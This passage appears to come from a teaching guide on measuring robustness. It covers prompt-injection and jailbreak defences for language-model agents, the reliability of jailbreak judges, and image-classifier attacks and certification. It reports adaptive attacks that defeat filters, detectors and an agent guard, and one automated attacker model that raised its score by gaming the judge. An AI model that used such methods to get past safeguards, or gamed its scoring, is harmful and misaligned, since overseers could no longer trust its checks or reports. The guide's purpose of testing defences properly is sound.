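MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark's fixed attacks. The other four defences did no better against adaptive attackers. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction, let through 98% of jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training, let through 100%. StruQ, also a training method, and Data Sentinel, which checks inputs with a secret phrase, failed in every case tested.

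A low attack success rate may also be due to the underlying model rather than the defence. With MetaSecAlign as the agent, the standard attack succeeded 1% of the time with Spotlighting and only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the rate from 30% to 28%. A project can't separate the two effects unless it also attacks the undefended model.

These results don't show that every defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, which suit fewer tasks, because the attack can't succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so their numbers can't be used to rank them. The models date from 2025. But within each row of the table, the defence and the model stayed the same and only the attack changed.

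### How many attempts the attacker gets

For text, the number of attempts can take the place of ε on the horizontal axis. If tᵢ is the number of attempts before the first success on goal i, the success rate within k attempts is

$$S(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[t_i\le k\big]$$

where N is the number of goals and tᵢ is infinite if the attack never succeeds. The curve can only rise with k. Nasr and colleagues allowed the search up to 800 attempts per scenario, although it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Among the scenarios it broke, the median number of attempts was 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. A test that stopped after ten attempts would have missed at least half of these successes.

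People and the search both attacked 29 of the same scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

The competition also shows why a project should state the denominator of its success rate. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submitted attacks succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 170 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. MELON would then increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, but it wouldn't stop a persistent one.

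The success rate per submission also depends on who submits. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, and differences in the submitters' skill and effort are a more plausible explanation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that aren't comparable.

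### An adaptive test that was too weak

JBShield is a jailbreak defence that measures a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal in a model's internal activations. Its detector flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its developers did test it adaptively, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked it again with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

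The first attack targeted the model's tendency to refuse and ignored the detector. It succeeded on 1% to 6% of the prompts it produced, which would have seemed to confirm the original claim. An attack on both the model and the detector succeeded 53.4% of the time. The same attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against JBShield's second component, which alters the activations to steer the model back towards a safe answer.

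Both figures leave out 12 of the 100 harmful requests, for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Across all 100 requests, the success rates are 47% and 27%. Derya and Sunar also recalibrated the detector with different amounts of data, and the attack then succeeded on 43.6% to 64.1% of the prompts it produced. An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or not, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they are far from zero.

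Derya and Sunar then proposed a defence, with a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. It caught all 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, but that attack had inspired its design. On nine standard kinds of jailbreak, its detection rate ranged from 58% to 100% and was lower than JBShield's on three of them. Their adaptive attacks on the new defence succeeded on at most 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps. Adaptive attacks are a much better test than a fixed list, but people who didn't design the defence still need to attack it.

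### Checking the judge

The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate more than a defence does. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 model responses. Precision is the share of responses flagged as harmful that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, gives the attack success rate according to each judge. The rate according to the human labels was 45%.

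| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Reported success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a general chat model | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general chat model | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

A project that used the smallest model as its judge would have reported 3% and might have called the system secure. The three chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges or judges with better instructions may do better. The whole check ran on one free graphics processor.

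Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the classifier, where it turns 53% into 44%, but it makes the Qwen2.5-7B estimate slightly worse because that judge's main error is missing harmful responses. Correcting both errors requires

$$\text{estimated true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The evaluator should measure the judge's precision and recall on the project's own responses, since judges do worse on unfamiliar ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks and found that four established judges were often close to chance. Their data include only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excludes most plain refusals. The judges would probably be more accurate on an ordinary mix of responses. Using several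 judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimously wrong.

False alarms accumulate over many attempts, as chance errors do with a randomised image classifier. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to give one on 63% of requests after 100 independent attempts at each. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

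An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, ran into this problem while developing ShadowMem, a guard for agents. One part keeps notes on what the agent has done, and another uses the notes to approve or block each new action. Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on attacks that spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking steps. Without a guard, all of these attacks succeeded.

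They also tried an adaptive attacker who knew the design and targeted both parts of the guard:

| Version of the guard | Success of the original attack (%) | Success of the adaptive attack (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, no training | 0.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Training, no notes | 16.7 | 25.0 | 77.8 |
| Notes and training (ShadowMem) | 8.3 | 12.5 | 94.4 |

The untrained version blocked every harmless task, which made it useless. Its 0% under the original attack, the best result of the three versions, is therefore no evidence that it could recognise an attack. The adaptive attack confirmed this, because the attacker's messages led the guard to approve actions that it would otherwise have blocked, making the untrained version the least secure of the three.

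The test was small. All the attack success rates in the table are multiples of 1/24, which suggests about 24 attack tasks, and 94.4% is 17 of the 18 held-out harmless tasks. The difference between 8.3% and 12.5% could be a single task, but the untrained version clearly fails even with so few tasks.

On AgentDojo, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the lowest rate in that table, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small gains in robustness if someone tuned them to an acceptable number of false alarms.

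### A test that a small project can run

Suppose a student adds a filter to a chat assistant that reads emails. A sound test could work like this:

1. State which text the attacker controls, what the attacker sees after each attempt, and the maximum number of attempts, for example 100 per goal.
2. Choose 50 goals that are harmless in themselves and that a program can check, such as making the assistant print a code word or call a dummy tool.
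3. Divide the known attack prompts by type and keep whole types out of the filter's design and tuning. A random split would put near-copies of the same prompt on both sides.
4. Run an attacker that receives feedback, either an existing automated search or a few classmates who know how the filter works, on an isolated copy of the system.
5. Give the attacker the same number of attempts on the assistant without the filter.
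6. Check every reported success by hand, along with a random sample of the reported failures.
7. Run both versions on at least 100 harmless requests, including some that resemble attacks, such as an email that asks the user to change a password. Count completed tasks, because an evasive answer is not a refusal but is still useless.

Project teams should design the attack as carefully as any adaptive attack, starting from a description of the defence. *Claudini* goes further and proposes that defences should, at a minimum, be tested with an automated search for new attack methods.

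If a program can't check the goals, the project needs a judge, and the hand-checked sample must include responses that the judge didn't flag. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses. The student reads all 100 and finds that 80 are harmful, then reads 100 of the other 900 and finds five more. This suggests about 45 harmful responses among the 900, so the total is about 125 and the true rate is about 12.5% instead of the reported 10%. Precision is 80% and recall is 64%. Correcting for precision alone would have lowered the estimate to 8%.

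The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Test | Without the filter (%) | With the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompts used in tuning, one attempt | 30 | 2 |
| Held-out types of prompt, one attempt | 32 | 14 |
| Attacker with feedback, up to 100 attempts | 90 | 78 |
| Harmless requests completed | 96 | 81 |

The filter stops nearly all the attacks in the first row, but the results on held-out prompts show that much of this gain came from tuning on similar prompts. An attacker with 100 attempts per goal still reaches 78% of the goals, and the filter makes the assistant 15 points less useful. The filter may still be worth having against people who paste in old prompts, if the project limits its claim to them. With 50 goals, 100 attempts per goal and two versions of the assistant, the main attack takes at most 10,000 attempts.

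## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

A student with one graphics processor (GPU) and a few weeks can't run every possible test on every image, but the standard attacks take minutes on small images. Most of the student's time goes into checking those attacks and designing one for the specific defence.

### What the attacks cost

A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through the model for one image. FGSM needs one per image, and PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts needs up to 1,000. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein run APGD with cross-entropy for 100 iterations, then targeted APGD and targeted FAB for 100 iterations each against each of nine wrong classes, and finally Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The total is at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 predictions per image.

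The times below assume a GPU that manages 2,000 gradient evaluations or 6,000 predictions per second, an invented speed for a small CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack on 1,000 images | Gradient evaluations, at most | Further predictions, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,000 | 0 | Under a second |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100,000 | 0 | 50 seconds |
| PGD, 100 steps, ten starts | 1 million | 0 | 8 minutes |
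| AutoAttack | 1.9 million | 5 million | 30 minutes |

On a network 20 times slower, AutoAttack would take about ten hours. Timing one batch is enough to adapt the table to another model.

Real runs usually take less compute because AutoAttack skips images it has already broken. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted 43.2 million forward and 10.7 million backward passes for a CIFAR-10 network with 54% accuracy under AutoAttack. These counts are consistent with the full test set of 10,000 images, so 1,000 images would take about a tenth as many. Fragile models take less compute to evaluate. A network with 1.35% accuracy needed only 3.1 million forward and 2.3 million backward passes.

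The attack that Liu and colleagues propose needs even less computation. It records which starting directions worked against a model and reuses them, and at each restart it drops a growing share of the images that look hardest to break. On average, it used about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes, and measured accuracy was 0.1 points lower. It relies on gradients, so a project that uses it still needs a separate gradient-free attack. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds a fast minimum-norm attack before AutoAttack's four components, which makes the test up to twice as fast without weakening it.

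### A plan in order of cost

This plan is for 1,000 test images. The last column gives the most that a project can claim if it leaves out a step.

| Step | Work | Claim without this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the threat model and check the budget in pixel units | No attacks | None, because nobody could test it |
| 2. Measure clean accuracy and run FGSM | 1,000 gradient evaluations | Accuracy under attack, with no way to judge what the defence costs |
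| 3. Run PGD for 100 steps, then for 200 steps on 100 of the images | 120,000 gradient evaluations | "FGSM fools the model on this share of images" |
| 4. Look for signs of a failed attack and run Square Attack on 100 images | About 500,000 predictions | Accuracy under PGD, with no conclusion about robustness |
| 5. Attack the defence itself, if there is one | Several days of design, varying computation | "Resists attacks made without knowledge of the defence" |
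| 6. Repeat PGD at six more budgets | 600,000 gradient evaluations | A result at one ε, with no general ranking of models |
| 7. Add nine random starts and AutoAttack | Up to 2.8 million gradient evaluations and 5 million predictions | Accuracy under PGD with one start |
| 8. Test another threat model | About 1 million gradient evaluations | Robustness to the tested kind of change only |
| 9. Certify the predictions | About 100 million predictions | An upper bound, with no guaranteed minimum |

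The adaptive attack comes before the larger runs because most of them would be unnecessary if it succeeded. Anyone short of time should drop steps from the bottom of the table, though using fewer images is often better. Testing 200 images instead of 1,000 makes the result less precise but doesn't otherwise change the claim.

Before relying on the PGD result, the student should run the same code on a public model from RobustBench, which covers more than 120 defences according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). If the attack leaves that model with much higher accuracy than the leaderboard shows, the attack code or its settings are probably wrong. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the project's own model with the defence removed; if the attack fails there too, it is probably broken.

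Anyone comparing dozens of models may want a fast way to choose which to attack. Talluri describes a score, based on how well a network's internal features separate the classes, that is about 30 times faster than running PGD. He reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack. At 0.81, the score would order nearly one pair of models in ten differently from AutoAttack. Its developers validated it only on convolutional networks, and it finds no adversarial examples, so it can't support a robustness claim.

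### How many images are enough

If a model withstands the attacks on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a measured accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends 9.8 percentage points either way on 100 images, 3.1 on 1,000 and 1.0 on 10,000. The evaluator should draw the images at random before the first attack and save the list, since choosing them afterwards can bias the score.

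This formula fails close to 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds in none of 300 trials, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval is better here because its upper limit with no successes in n trials is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 1.3% for 300 trials. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, report this interval for a defence of language-model agents that stopped all 300 attacks. But the 300 trials were 20 repetitions of five attack wordings in each of three scenarios, so the interval doesn't apply to other wordings.

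The same limit applies to image attacks. The Minot State project's FGSM accuracy of 60.20% at ε = 0.15 has a 95% interval from 59.2% to 61.2%, but its PGD accuracy is more than 26 points below that interval. Testing more images would only have narrowed the interval around 60%.

When two models are tested on the same images, the evaluator should compare them image by image. If *a* is the number of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, *b* is the number that only model B does, and *n* is the total, the difference in accuracy is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*a* + *b*)/*n*. Suppose A scores 52% and B scores 49% on 1,000 images. If *a* is 80 and *b* is 50, A leads by 3.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of ±2.2 points. If *a* is 280 and *b* is 250, the lead is the same but the margin is ±4.5 points, so A's lead could be due to chance.

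These intervals treat the trained model as fixed. A claim about a training method also needs several models trained from different random seeds, because two runs of the same code can produce networks with different robustness.

### A lower bound from randomised smoothing

Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any network architecture. The method turns an ordinary network f into a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common answer.

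If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A under the noise, and p_A is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter g's answer, where

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which is 0 at 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99.

The proof looks for the worst network consistent with p_A. If the attacker moves the image by δ, all its noisy copies move by δ too. The network that suffers most from this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. On that network, the probability of the top class falls to

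$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. No other network with the same p_A can do worse, so the guarantee holds for f as well.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f classifies 98,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a cat picture as "cat". The observed share is 0.98, but the true probability could be slightly lower, so the method uses a lower confidence limit. At the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues use, the limit is 0.9786, and

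$$R=0.25\times\Phi^{-1}(0.9786)=0.25\times2.03\approx0.51$$

The certificate therefore covers the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. If there were only 1,000 copies and 980 were classified as "cat", the confidence limit would be lower and the radius would shrink to about 0.44, too small for that budget.

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. If a hypothetical attack on the same classifier at that radius left 58% accuracy, true robust accuracy on those images would lie between 49% and 58%, apart from the small chance of false certificates.

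The bounds can be much closer. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that its developers had certified by a different method at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its verified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. Its accuracy under the original paper's attack was 96.38%.

Certification requires a lot of computation but is feasible. On an RTX 2080 Ti, an older GPU, it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about four hours for 1,000 images, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

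The certificate applies to g, so attacking f and certifying g would give bounds on two different models. The network f also has to classify noisy images well, which usually requires training on them. A network trained only on clean digits, like the Minot State one, would probably need retraining before the certificates would be useful.

Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 balls. To cover every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius would have to be at least 1.74. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25. More noise raises this limit but lowers clean accuracy, which on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing for regions of other shapes.

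A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label can earn certificates everywhere. This doesn't affect certified accuracy on a labelled test set, because the evaluator counts only correct predictions. In a deployed system, however, nobody knows the label, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong class. This is a good reason not to show users a certificate as proof that an input is safe.

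Cullen and colleagues also recommend hiding certificates from untrusted users, because an attacker can use them to guide a search. This may slow an attacker who lacks the model, but it doesn't help under a white-box threat model, where the attacker can compute the certificates directly.

### A one-page report

This example describes an invented project that adds an image filter to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

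| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At ℓ∞ 8/255, the filter adds no measurable robustness to adversarial training |
| Threat model | The attacker wants any wrong label, knows the weights and the filter, and can change each pixel value in the file by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Test images | 1,000 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set, list attached |
| Clean accuracy | 812 of 1,000 with the filter, 824 without |
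| Attack settings | PGD with margin loss, 100 steps of 1/255, ten random starts; standard AutoAttack; doubling the PGD steps broke two more images |
| Accuracy curve with the filter | 81.2% at 0, 73.0% at 2/255, 63.5% at 4/255, 44.1% at 8/255, 13.2% at 16/255, 0% at 32/255 |
| Per-image worst case at 8/255 | 441 of 1,000 with the filter (95% interval 41% to 47%), 446 without |
| Adaptive attempts | PGD through a smooth approximation of the filter left 45.0%; images transferred from the unfiltered network left 49.2%; averaging gradients over small shifts broke no further images |
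| Not tested | Other norms, rotations, patches, printed images |
| Code and weights | The exact versions behind these figures, the altered images, and one command that classifies an image with the full defence |

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long table of near-duplicates. The report should also include the failed averaging attempt, so that a later evaluator can try something else.

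Releasing code and weights saves other people a lot of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. The released model should be the one that produced the reported figures, since a retrained copy may behave differently.

### Rewriting an overstated conclusion

Suppose a student had obtained the Minot State results for grey-level reduction and written:

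> Our defence makes the digit classifier robust to adversarial attacks and improves its accuracy by 14 points.

(Hummel and colleagues made no such claim.) The experiment supports this version:

> We attacked the undefended network with 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 0.15 on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Reducing the altered images to 16 grey levels raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. The attack did not account for the grey-level reduction, so 46.56% is only an upper bound on the defended network's robust accuracy at this budget. We did not test the defence at other budgets, and we did not test other kinds of change.

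The new version replaces "robust" with the attack, norm and budget, and it states which network the attack used. If a later adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 5%, the new version would still be true, but the original sentence would not. The title and abstract need the same care because many readers read only those.

### Questions for a supervisor or reviewer

A supervisor could work through the checklist published by Carlini and colleagues, but they warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some of the strongest defences of the time, including adversarial training with PGD, did not satisfy every item. The first item is a reminder not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues also expected the common flaws to change after 2019.

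Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow these guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed attacks that needed new settings for every defence, and offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test". A project can't treat it as a final test, because it overrates the robustness of dummy-class defences.

The questions below apply to claims that a model is robust, not to claims that it is vulnerable. If the answer to a question matches the middle column, the claim is unsupported, although the model might still be robust.

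| Question | Answer that invalidates the claim | Answer that only limits it |
|---|---|---|
| What could the attacker change, and who checked the units? | The code applied a smaller budget than the report states | The project tested only one norm |
| Did anyone attack the complete defence with full knowledge of it? | No, yet the project calls the defence robust | Yes, but with only one or two strategies |
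| Did PGD do at least as well as FGSM, and did accuracy fall to chance at a very large ε? | No, and nobody found out why | Yes, but the large-ε test used only 100 images |
| What happened when the number of steps doubled? | Accuracy fell sharply, and the project kept the earlier figure | Accuracy fell by a few tenths of a point |
| Did a gradient-free attack break images that PGD missed? | Yes, many, and the project left them out of the score | Yes, a few, and the score includes them |
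| Which images does the score count? | Different images for the two models in the comparison, chosen after the attack | A small random sample, reported with its interval |
| What is the baseline? | An accuracy figure that a later attack has refuted | A sound figure, but at a single ε |
| Could the altered inputs exist in the application? | No, yet the project claims to protect the deployed system | The project tested records, not real objects, and claims no more |
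| Can someone else repeat the result? | The released code gives much lower accuracy under attack | The project released no code or weights |

Checking the baseline often exposes a false improvement. If a defence's developers reported 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that new work should use 80% as the baseline.

Some answers will be "we didn't check". Running the missing test shows how serious the omission is, and a reviewer who has the code can often do that in less time than it takes to argue about it. A student could base a whole project on such tests. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-evaluate existing defences.
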